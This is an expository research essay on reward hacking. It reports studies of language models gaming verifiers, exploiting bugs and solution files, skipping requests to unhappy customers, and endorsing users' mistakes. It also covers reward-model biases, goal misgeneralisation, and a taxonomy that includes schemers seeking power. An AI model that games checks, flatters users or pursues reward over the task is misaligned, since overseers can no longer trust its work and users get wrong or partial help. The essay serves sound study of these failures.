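A proxy that is merely coarse might be safe. Suppose a new check gives 1 to either honest repair and 0 to special-casing. It gives 80% and 90% the same score, but it does not reverse any comparison between the three policies, so it is unhackable on this list.

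However, the assistant's policy is usually stochastic. Suppose one policy makes the better repair 99% of the time and special-cases the tests the other 1%. It scores 0.99 on the new check and serves 89.2% of uses on average. A policy that always makes the partial repair scores 1 but serves only 80%. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true return, so the check is still hackable.

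Skalse and colleagues prove that almost all pairs of Markov rewards are hackable in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, if every stochastic policy is allowed. Two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return. In the first case the proxy is as good as the true reward, and in the second at least one of the two cannot guide the choice of policy.

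The proof relies on a simple fact about returns. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later times discounted. The return is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

so it rises or falls in a straight line as these counts change. One can picture the policies as points on a map. Suppose the proxy return rises by 1 for every kilometre north, and the true return rises by 1 for every kilometre north and by 1 for every kilometre east. Somebody who walks one kilometre north and two kilometres west gains 1 on the proxy and loses 1 on the true return. A walk of this kind exists whenever the two returns do not rise in exactly the same direction, provided there is room to walk. Looking only at policies that are nearly the best, or nearly deterministic, does not help, because such sets still leave room for a short walk in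 any direction.

On a finite list of policies there may be no such room, since a small change to a policy gives one that is not on the list. Skalse and colleagues show that a finite list generally has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by adding the condition that the counts for the policies must not all lie on one line. The counts for two policies, for example, always lie on one line, and a proxy that distinguishes the two policies either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

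Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to illustrate a safe proxy reward for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a small environment. The true reward is 1 for each of three rooms cleaned. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because a higher proxy score means at least one more of those rooms is cleaned, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most one. If she rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. A reward can leave out some of what matters, but only if everything it leaves out matters no more, taken together, than any single thing it includes. Few practical rewards are likely to meet that condition.

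The definition is very strict. The policy that always makes partial repairs does a decent job, so it seems harsh to call the coarse check hackable because of it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their standard may be too strict, and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Some misrankings hardly matter, since a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change that its reward would undervalue.

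*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition should apply only to reasonable proxies and should say how low the true reward must fall. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition. The proxy and the true reward must be correlated under a reference policy, and the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the assistant begins by making each kind of honest repair half the time, so that it serves 85% of uses. Test scores then correlate perfectly with uses served, but the policy with the highest test score serves only 10% of uses. The ten tests are therefore hackable by this weaker standard too.

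### What models did in 2026

The mathematical possibility of hacking does not show how often it arises in training. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to isolating the cause. The researchers gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule to tell them apart, such as that a train goes east if it carries a red car. A simple checking program confirms only that the answer assigns the right direction to every listed train, so a model can pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one, without finding any rule. The researchers' stricter program renames all the trains and cars before checking the answer, so that a list of the old names fails while a rule about red cars still works.

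Two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters trained for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the simple check and the other by the strict one. In the first copy, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then diverged. By the end, it scored about 3.5 points higher on the simple check, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the second copy, the difference stayed near zero. Since the copies differed only in the check that supplied the reward, the simple check must have caused the first copy to take the shortcut.

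Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 tasks, and this evidence is more mixed. GPT-5 nano took the shortcut in 368 tasks and the larger GPT-5 in only 4. Models that had apparently not gone through reinforcement learning with automatic checks never took it. However, two Olmo models that had gone through it never took the shortcut either, although a later version with longer training took it 13 times. OpenAI does not publish its training methods in full, so the researchers had to make assumptions about how it trained its models.

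Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models in small grid worlds and recorded both the reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one world, a boat is meant to go round a track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The two largest models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. They earned about 22 points while their hidden score ended near 0. Completing laps would have brought about 50 on each measure, so the exploit was not the best way to earn the reward. The models found it early, and training strengthened it before they had tried a full lap. Skalse and colleagues had this sort of case in mind when they refused to assume that training finds the best policy. In another grid world, where the reward and the hidden score were the same, training succeeded with models of every size.

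Habits of this kind may also outlast training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a customer-service assistant is supposed to invite every customer to rate it, but can skip the angry ones. In another, one of several task files is empty, and the model can invent an answer that passes a loose format check.

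Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each with one version from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after it. In every pair the later version exploited the settings more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because the training had included many coding tasks. Some earlier versions could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability. The researchers also could not tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

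*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) makes exploitation easier to count by hiding opportunities for it in 21 text-based games. Examples include a file containing the solution and a bug in the rules, and software records when a model uses one. Twelve models played each game in five runs of three rounds. The average rate of exploitation was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited bugs in 34.8% of runs on average but tampered with an opponent's instructions in 3.8%.

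These figures may include behaviour that was not deliberate cheating, because the software counts opening the solution file as an exploit even if the model was only looking around, and the instructions for this test did not forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues still think much of the behaviour was deliberate. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the rules forbade a move and then made it anyway, and in a word game with ten rounds, a model that had exploited the game once almost always did so again.

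Harder tasks led to more exploitation in two of these studies. In the train puzzles, models took 40 shortcuts in the easier ten levels and 458 in the harder ten. Roth and colleagues found the same tendency in most of the models and games they examined. One would expect this from training, because an exploit may be the only thing that earns reward when honest attempts nearly always fail. On easier tasks, successful honest attempts earn as much as exploits do, so training does little to favour exploits.

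### Must every reward follow a correlate?

These results show that particular rewards depended on features that merely accompany good work. They don't show that every single-number reward must do so. Nor does the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, since it compares a proxy with a true reward that is also a single number. If the assistant's reward were the share of uses its patch serves, and nothing else mattered, there would be nothing to hack. The theorem shows that a nearly correct reward can still be unsafe, but it doesn't rule out a reward that is exactly right.

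The train experiment supports the same conclusion. Each copy of the model learned from a single number, by the same algorithm, but only one learned to list names, so the problem was what the number depended on.

The theorem does count against rewarding one narrow task and ignoring everything else. Passing tests can be treated as a proxy for everything people care about, including the unfinished drafts that a patch might delete. Skalse and colleagues argue that such a narrow reward will always be hackable relative to a reward that covers everything people care about. They conclude that a reward must either encode broad human values or risk being hacked, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions because their definition is so strict. A reward can therefore correctly reflect every reason it includes and still lead a system to act against the reasons it omits.

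### Would better checks close the gap?

Better checks can sometimes close it completely. Suppose the designer replaces the ten fixed tests with ten fresh ones for every attempt, drawn at random from the ways people use the program. Special-casing now passes 1 test in 10 on average, the partial repair 8 and the better repair 9. For every policy, including every mixture of the three, the expected score equals the share of uses served. The two rankings are therefore identical, and the new reward is unhackable even by the strict standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives this approach some general support, with a proof that the rewards its method produces are not hackable in the weaker sense.

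But the designer of the fresh tests has to know how people use the program and have software that can decide whether the program served them. Helff and colleagues could write their strict check because they knew in advance that the names of trains do not matter and that the colours of cars might. As with the delivery robot's memory, somebody has to identify what matters first, or at least find a way to vary it while holding its correlates fixed. The designers of the Lego task could have added a condition about the top face only if they had thought of an upside-down brick.

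The near-zero difference in the train experiment is also weaker evidence than it may seem. It shows that the second copy did not rely on names, but a model could still describe each eastbound train by its complete list of features. Such an answer would survive the renaming and pass both checks, leaving no difference to measure, though it is not the general rule the task asked for.

Another repair is to tell the model not to exploit the task, but this works only in part. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicit prohibitions reduced exploitation in every model except one, whose rate was already low, but some exploitation remained. They named the exploit available in each setting, and they expect prohibitions to have weaker effects in practice, where nobody knows every exploit beforehand. Roth and colleagues also found that instructions forbidding exploits reduced them without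 eliminating them.

So the reply refutes the claim that every reward must track a correlate, because for some tasks people can write a check that does not. It is less help to a designer who has to train a system before she knows what her check has missed. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy separately before anyone relies on it.

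More tests of whether a program runs correctly would not measure its style, and a maintainer may still reject the program because of its style. Engineers usually reward qualities like style through a reward model, but this model makes errors that the trained system can also learn to exploit.

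## What do reward models learned from human judgements respond to?

To build a reward model, engineers usually start with a language model that already follows instructions. They replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the model on people's choices between answers. Using that number to train another model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

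### From choices to scores

The standard recipe uses a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$ to question $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose four programmers compare two patches and three of them choose A. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. A gap of ln 3, about 1.10, fits best because it gives exactly 75%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 100.9 would fit as well as 2 and 0.9.

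The three programmers who chose A may have had different reasons. Perhaps one found it easier to follow, and another noticed that B would fail in leap years. The third may have picked A only because it came first on the screen, which does not count in its favour. The data contain only the choices, three for A and one for B, so the best-fitting reward gap is 1.10 whatever led to them.

Thousands of comparisons can still reveal much about what influences raters' choices. If programmers keep choosing the more readable patch whatever else differs, readability will predict their choices and the reward model can learn to score it. This is harder when the readable patches usually differ from the others in another way too.

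### How length earns points

Suppose that every pair contains one correct answer and one wrong one, and that raters always choose the correct one, whatever its length. The correct answer is longer in 80% of pairs. The reward model can measure length exactly, but its internal feature for correctness identifies the correct answer only 70% of the time, regardless of which answer is longer.

Let $c$ be 1 for the answer with the mark and 0 for the other, and let $l$ be 1 for the longer answer and 0 for the shorter. The Bradley-Terry scores that best predict the raters' choices are

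$$r = 0.85\,c + 1.39\,l$$

where 0.85 is ln(0.7/0.3) and 1.39 is ln(0.8/0.2). A long answer without the mark therefore scores 1.39 and beats a short answer with it, which scores 0.85. The formula gives the long answer a 63% chance of being chosen, and in such pairs the raters do choose it 63% of the time. The reward model has made no statistical mistake. It gives more points for length than for apparent correctness although no rater cared about length.

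A language model trained on these scores can gain 1.39 points by padding a wrong answer without making it correct. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not help, since it would only measure the 80% more precisely. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about such correlations in general. A better detector would partly help. If the mark were right 99% of the time, its weight would rise to 4.60 and length could no longer outweigh it. But length would still add 1.39 points, so the longer of two answers that looked equally correct would still score higher.

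Real reward models show the same tendency. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Singhal and others that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF brought to chat models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.37 for one reward model and 0.27 for another. Longer answers may have been better in some of these comparisons, so the correlations alone do not prove an error. It is harder to defend scoring answers by their exclamation marks, bold type or number of paragraphs, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists among possible biases.

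### Agreeing with the user

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how reward models score it. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting uncertainty. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models.

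On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score. Corrections scored higher on most questions, so these reward models did not simply reward agreement. But a system trained on the scores would learn to endorse the mistake more often on the questions where doing so scored higher. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a mistake 20% of the time before training, and agreeing answers score 1 point more than corrections. After training, it will agree about 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 65% with $\beta = 2$. If agreeing answers scored 1 point less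 than corrections, training with $\beta = 1$ would reduce agreement to about 8%.

To test this prediction, they generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. With more candidates, agreement rose on the questions where the reward model scored agreeing answers higher and fell on the others.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that two effects may lead raters to favour a wrong answer. A rater may prefer an answer that seems supportive, even if he does not share the user's belief. Or he may share the mistake and think the agreeing answer is true. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answers. There is some evidence for the first effect. They report that Sharma and others found people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's views, even after allowing for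 truthfulness and other qualities.

The two raters differ in a way that can't be seen in the data. The first chose on some basis other than accuracy, while the second rightly tried to reward truth but was wrong about which answer was true. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds the rater's condition as a possible influence. A tired rater might choose whichever answer is easier to skim, and his tiredness would then help explain the choice without being a fact about either answer.

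### Marking mathematics without the question

Correctness in mathematics should be easier to reward than helpfulness, because the problems have definite answers. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct, some judging the whole solution and others each step.

The researchers altered the reward model's input by removing the question, the first or second half of the solution, or everything except the final answer. They also paired solutions with the wrong questions and replaced the numbers in questions with random ones. Among the deletions, removing the question generally changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Replacing the numbers changed the scores more than removing the question.

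They then used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. The figures below are the average percentages of correct answers on four sets of problems, for a strong mathematical model with 16 candidates per problem and a much weaker general model with 8:

| What the reward model saw | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
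| no question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| no first half of solution | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| no second half of solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Because reward models did nearly as well without the question, Xu and colleagues infer that they check whether a solution is coherent and do not really assess whether it solves the problem. This seems too strong, since a solution usually repeats much of the question. If it begins "3 boxes with 12 eggs each make 36 eggs", a teacher could mark most of it without seeing the problem. A reward model could likewise do nearly as well without the question and still use the question when it is there.

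The other alterations suggest that the verifier does use the question. If a problem is changed to have 15 eggs in each box, the old solution is wrong, so a good verifier should change its score. The scores did change, but the reported error measures only the size of the change, not its direction. When the solutions are paired with the wrong question, almost all of them are wrong for it and there is no sensible way to rank them, so a verifier that used the question would select little better than chance, as happened with the weak model.

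The loss from removing the question is also larger than it looks. For the weak model, selection with full information gained 10.4 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points. Removing the first half of the solution reduced it by the same amount, and removing the second half by slightly less. For the strong model, selection gained only 2.1 points, and removing the question reduced that by 0.4, which is small enough that it could be noise.

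The experiment does support the weaker conclusion that these reward models can give high scores to a well-constructed solution even when the input doesn't show what problem it was meant to solve. They might therefore give a high score to a solution that is based on a misreading of the problem but is otherwise free of errors. Xu and colleagues chose models that estimate correctness over models fitted to people's preferences, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the reward models discussed above.

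### Correlates, causes and reasons

A feature may go with high ratings, it may cause them, and it may be a reason why the answer is good. These relations often coincide, but any of them can fail:

| Feature of an answer | Goes with high ratings? | Causes high ratings? | Makes the answer good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy that raters check | yes | yes | yes |
| length, when raters care only about accuracy but accurate answers are longer | yes | no | no |
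| agreement with a user's mistake, when raters like agreement | yes | yes | no |
| a needed safety warning that raters overlook | no | no | yes |

Researchers can test whether a feature affects ratings by changing only that feature and asking people to judge again, but this is difficult even for length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used answers generated to differ in quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. People preferred the better answer only 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer one would have been far more accurate. The researchers then reversed the lengths and asked returning raters to judge the pairs again. They warn that even this does not isolate a bias towards length, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer to a set length may change its quality.

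Even a perfect experiment would establish only what causes ratings. If it showed that people rate an answer more highly when it endorses their mistakes, a reward model that captured exactly what causes their ratings would reward sycophancy. It would also give no reward for a safety warning that had no effect on anyone's choice.

### Repairing one bias at a time

The simplest fix is to subtract points for the unwanted feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with an ordinary reward model and a penalty for length. At the highest penalty, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (roughly word-sized pieces of text). But the model also became more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was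 responsible. It probably discouraged phrases admitting uncertainty because they make answers longer.

The penalty removed one correlate but made another more rewarding to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can reliably distinguish this outcome from a successful repair, because the trained model may produce answers unlike those in the collection. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to show success.

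Wang and colleagues try to make the score independent of a chosen feature, such as length. Ideally, two answers that differed only in length would get the same score. Such pairs are hard to obtain, so the researchers group answers by length and penalise the reward model when the distribution of scores differs between groups.

The penalty can go wrong when length and quality really are related. In the example above, it would penalise a perfect reward for correctness, which would give long answers higher scores on average because more of them are correct. Wang and colleagues also test a version that compares lengths separately among the answers raters chose and among those they rejected. This version would not penalise the perfect reward, since all the chosen answers in the example are correct and all the rejected ones are wrong.

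### Changing one quality at a time

Both of these repairs require someone to name the unwanted feature in advance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead start from the qualities that should matter, using a method called Crome:

1. A language model, which they call the oracle, lists qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
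2. A language model rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The method also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model learns to score them equally.

With 1.39 points for length, the formula predicts that raters will choose the longer of two otherwise similar answers 80% of the time. The third step labels the pair a tie, which corresponds to 50%, so training reduces the weight of length even though nobody has identified length as a problem. The second step also helps, provided that the rewritten answer is about as long as the original.

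Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. In a comparison based on one mid-sized language model, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model ranked 79.1% of pairs correctly on average and Crome ranked 85.5%. An earlier method that also adds artificial pairs reached 83.5%. Crome's gain over the standard model was largest for safety, from 69.3% to 84.1%. On difficult chat questions, Crome scored 65.8%, better than the standard model's 58.9% but worse than the earlier method's 69.2%.

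### Separating what predicts the choice

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a design that divides the reward model's internal summary of an answer into two parts, called causal and non-causal, without anyone having to list good or bad qualities. The score depends only on the causal part. A second component tries to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal part, while training alters that part to make the prediction fail. The two parts together must also contain enough information to reconstruct the original summary, which prevents the system from simply discarding inconvenient information.

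On dialogue data similar to its training data, CausalRM predicted 72.3% of human choices, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. On other dialogue benchmarks, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. The gain was larger when Yang and colleagues used the two reward models to train language models in mathematics. The language model trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems of a familiar kind, and the other solved 67.8%.

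Another experiment used training data with the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" added to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones, so that the phrase correlated with being chosen. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. The standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points on familiar dialogue data, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7.

This result is impressive, but the method doesn't guarantee that the part it labels "causal" contains only causes. The training objective sorts information by whether it predicts the rater's choice. The planted phrase predicted the choice in training, as length does in the example, so the objective gives some incentive to keep both in the causal part. Another term in the objective limits how much information that part can hold, which may have excluded the phrase. The experiment shows that the method resisted this phrase,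 but not that it can generally tell causes from correlates.

CausalRM also could not detect when a cause of ratings is a bad reason. If raters choose an answer because it flatters them, flattery both predicts and causes their choices, and the choices provide no evidence that it should not count.

### Who decides which qualities count?

The judgement that flattery should not count has to come from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues make that judgement when they choose length or sycophancy as a feature to neutralise, and they say in a footnote that "true" causality here means what the user believes to be true. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that trying to remove a bias means declaring the feature spurious, and that preference data alone do not fully settle whether it is.

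Crome assumes that an answer's real quality depends only on the question and a set of "causal attributes", which it approximates with a list from an oracle language model. The rewritten pairs then train the reward model to respond to those attributes instead of the features that usually accompany them. This can bring a score closer to the reasons why an answer is good, but only because the language model has already supplied the kinds of reasons to look for.

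A language model may identify what makes answers good quite well, since people have written a great deal about it. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker oracle, using a reward model that compares two answers directly. It still ranked 85.2% of RewardBench pairs correctly, against 80.6% for the standard version, so the gains do not depend on one particular oracle. But two oracles trained on similar writing may miss the same quality, and a benchmark will not reveal this if its makers missed it too.

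Suppose an oracle lists correctness, speed and readability as the qualities of a good patch, but omits whether the patch keeps users' unfinished drafts. Crome will then not deliberately create pairs that differ in this way. The reward model can learn that deleting drafts is bad only from the programmers' original choices, which will not reflect the deletion if the programmers did not notice it.

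## Would a reward that never erred produce a system that acts for the right reasons?

Suppose somebody found and corrected every omission of this kind, so that a patch earned 1 when it gave the program's users what they needed and 0 otherwise. The programming assistant's reward would then track the reasons for the repair perfectly. But training would still have to turn that reward into a disposition, and the usual training rule takes no account of why the assistant did what it did.

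### What the update contains

Engineers usually train language models on rewards with policy-gradient methods. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called its parameters and written $\theta$. After the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the simplest of these methods changes the parameters as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

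Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gave the action. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. As before, $\alpha$ is the step size and $A$ is the credit for the action relative to other attempts. The update moves the parameters along the gradient when the credit is positive and against it when the credit is negative.

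The reward enters this formula only through $A$, a single number that multiplies the whole update, so it cannot strengthen one motive for an action while weakening another. The model's existing tendencies also affect the update, because the gradient depends on the current parameters. But the gradient points toward whatever changes would make the action more probable, and these may not strengthen the process that produced the action this time.

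### Two dispositions with the same record

Imagine a much simpler assistant that chooses between two patches for each fault. Its choice depends on two parameters. The strength of its tendency to choose a patch that makes the code work is $u$, and the strength of its tendency to choose a patch that passes the check is $v$. In every training task the check is right, so the patch that works is also the patch that passes. The probability that the assistant chooses this patch is

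$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+v)}}$$

The gradient of $\log \pi$ is $1-\pi$ for both $u$ and $v$, so every update changes both by the same amount. If $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 0, the assistant chooses the good patch 73% of the time. When it does and receives a credit of 0.5, a step size of 1 raises both parameters by 0.5 × 0.27, or about 0.13. Negative credit for a bad patch also raises both equally, so $u$ stays exactly 1 ahead of $v$ however long training continues.

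Now give the assistant a task whose check is wrong, so that the working patch fails and the broken one passes. The two tendencies now favour different patches, and the probability of choosing the working one depends on $u - v$. The table compares two assistants that differ only in which tendency was stronger before training:

| Stronger tendency at the start | $u, v$ before | $u, v$ after | Right patch in training tasks | Working patch when the check is wrong |
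|---|---|---|---|---|
| make the code work | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 99.3% | 73% |
| pass the check | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 99.3% | 27% |

The reward never erred, and the two assistants have equally good records. But the new task depends on the difference between $u$ and $v$, which never mattered in training. A reward that fits several motives equally well cannot select one of them. The same problem arose with the shiny red pellets, and Dretske's account of learning did not resolve it either.

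Experiments have produced the same kind of failure in real networks, which do not have one parameter for each motive. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent had kept its skill at dodging obstacles but used it for the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

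Language models can fail in the same way. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained one to predict restaurant ratings from reviews selected so that those mentioning the ambience always had high ratings and the others always had low ones. Each review kept its real rating, but the model learned to rely on the mention of ambience and did badly on reviews where the relationship was reversed. They trained another model on mathematics problems in which the user proposes a solution that is always correct. It learned to praise and agree with the user, and then also agreed with users who were wrong. Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts without a reward signal, but the correct examples, like a correct reward, were consistent with both the intended behaviour and the unintended one.

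### What tips the balance

In the simple example, the assistant's tendencies before training decided the outcome. A language model gets its early tendencies mostly from text. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models on invented documents about reward hacking and found that the documents could make the models hack rewards more or less often. Most of the change came within the first 64 training steps, which covered about 59 million tokens. That is a lot of text on one subject, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary training text shifts the tendency.

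For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to exploit the problems very slowly unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. GPT-OSS models generalized much more readily from the exploits they had trained on to new ones. The same training can therefore produce different dispositions in different models.

Ease of learning also matters. Suppose the simple assistant's internal signal for "passes the check" is twice as strong as its signal for "works". The gradient for $v$ is twice as large, and each unit of $v$ has twice the effect on the choice, so the influence of the tendency to pass the check grows four times as fast as that of the tendency to make code work. If both start at zero, then when their combined influence reaches 5, the tendency to pass contributes 4 and the tendency to make code work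 contributes 1. The assistant still chooses the right patch in 99.3% of training tasks, but when the check is wrong it chooses the working patch only 5% of the time. If the tendency to make code work had started with a lead of 1, the assistant would still choose the working patch only about 20% of the time in those cases. This is a realistic worry because seeing whether a test passed is usually easier than working out what users need.

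More varied training can help if it includes tasks in which the two tendencies favour different patches and the reward goes to the patch that works. A successful attempt at such a task raises $u$ and lowers $v$ by the same amount. With the step size and credit used above, two successes would put $u$ ahead in the assistant that started with the stronger tendency to pass. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Adding programs in other languages would change nothing if every check were still right, because $u$ and $v$ would still rise together.

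If the reward were simply the result of the check, the same tasks would instead strengthen the tendency to pass the check. So the tasks have to vary, and the reward has to be right about the unusual ones.

A perfect reward can never separate the right motive, giving users what they need, from one rival motive, doing whatever earns the reward. If the reward never errs, both motives favour the same patch in every task that anyone could add. Correcting the reward's last mistakes removes the last training tasks in which they would favour different patches. The two motives could still lead to different behaviour later, when nobody is scoring the assistant's work or when the assistant has a chance to alter the score.

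### Does training make a system want reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training is less likely to produce a reward optimiser than many people assume. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward with the task undone to completing the task unrewarded. He expects that training will not usually make reward an agent's main goal.

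In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At first the robot's decisions depend on things like recognising rubbish and gripping it, so the updates strengthen those. Later the robot learns that pressing the button causes the updates. It could press the button itself, but by now its decisions are about rubbish. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons, so less rubbish would end up in the bin. A robot that understood this would leave the button alone.

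Turner argues that training can select for high reward without selecting for agents that aim at it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people do not generally try to have as many descendants as possible. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches its goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for seeking the reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

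This reply is right, but it shows only that the selection argument favours neither the reward nor the designer's goal. Turner's case against reward-seeking therefore depends on the other part of his argument, that training strengthens the agent's thoughts about the task before it has any thoughts about reward.

Turner also concludes that a reward is a tool for shaping the agent, not a statement of how good an outcome is, so a designer should choose it for the dispositions it will build. A teacher, for example, may praise a child's first clumsy drawing more warmly than a later, better one, because the praise is meant to encourage a habit. If Turner is right, a reward need not represent anybody's reasons accurately to shape an agent well, and representing them perfectly doesn't guarantee that it will.

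Turner has since narrowed his claims. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but later in 2022 he withdrew this as untrue in general. In 2023 he added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment to plan.

Planning systems such as R-Max do search for reward. But Steve Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argues that even a planning agent need not want the reward signal itself. In his account, the learning rule changes the agent's desires only when a reward is higher or lower than expected, and it attaches value to whatever the agent was thinking about just before. A child who eats sweets comes to want sweets. When she later learns that sweets produce certain signals in her brain, the sweets already predict the reward, so there is no prediction error left to change her desires, an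 effect Byrnes calls "finders keepers".

Something similar happens to the assistant with two tendencies. Once $u + v$ reaches 5, the gradient for each parameter is less than 0.01, so further training on the same tasks hardly changes $u$ or $v$, and whichever tendency grew first stays larger.

Byrnes nevertheless thinks that an agent could come to want reward to some degree, because it may sometimes be thinking about reward when the demon makes an edit. This is more cautious than Turner's prediction, and the caution seems justified for language models. A language model has read about tests, graders and rewards before its first update from reward, so it could think about them from the start. Turner acknowledged that he had not analysed language models. He also conceded that training on a wide range of tasks might favour reward-seeking. An interest in what earns the reward is useful to an agent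 whether it is collecting rubbish, writing sonnets or solving mazes, while a habit of collecting rubbish helps with only the first of these.

### Which motives survive training?

Alex Mallen's *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* approaches the question from the other end. Mallen asks which patterns of thought would cause behaviour that leads training to preserve those same patterns, so that they still influence the system in deployment, when people put it to use. He gives three prominent answers:

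- Fitness-seekers pursue the reward, or their own survival through training, for its own sake.
- Schemers pursue it as a means to long-term power, which they want for some other purpose.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to score well, such as special-casing tests and telling users what they like to hear.

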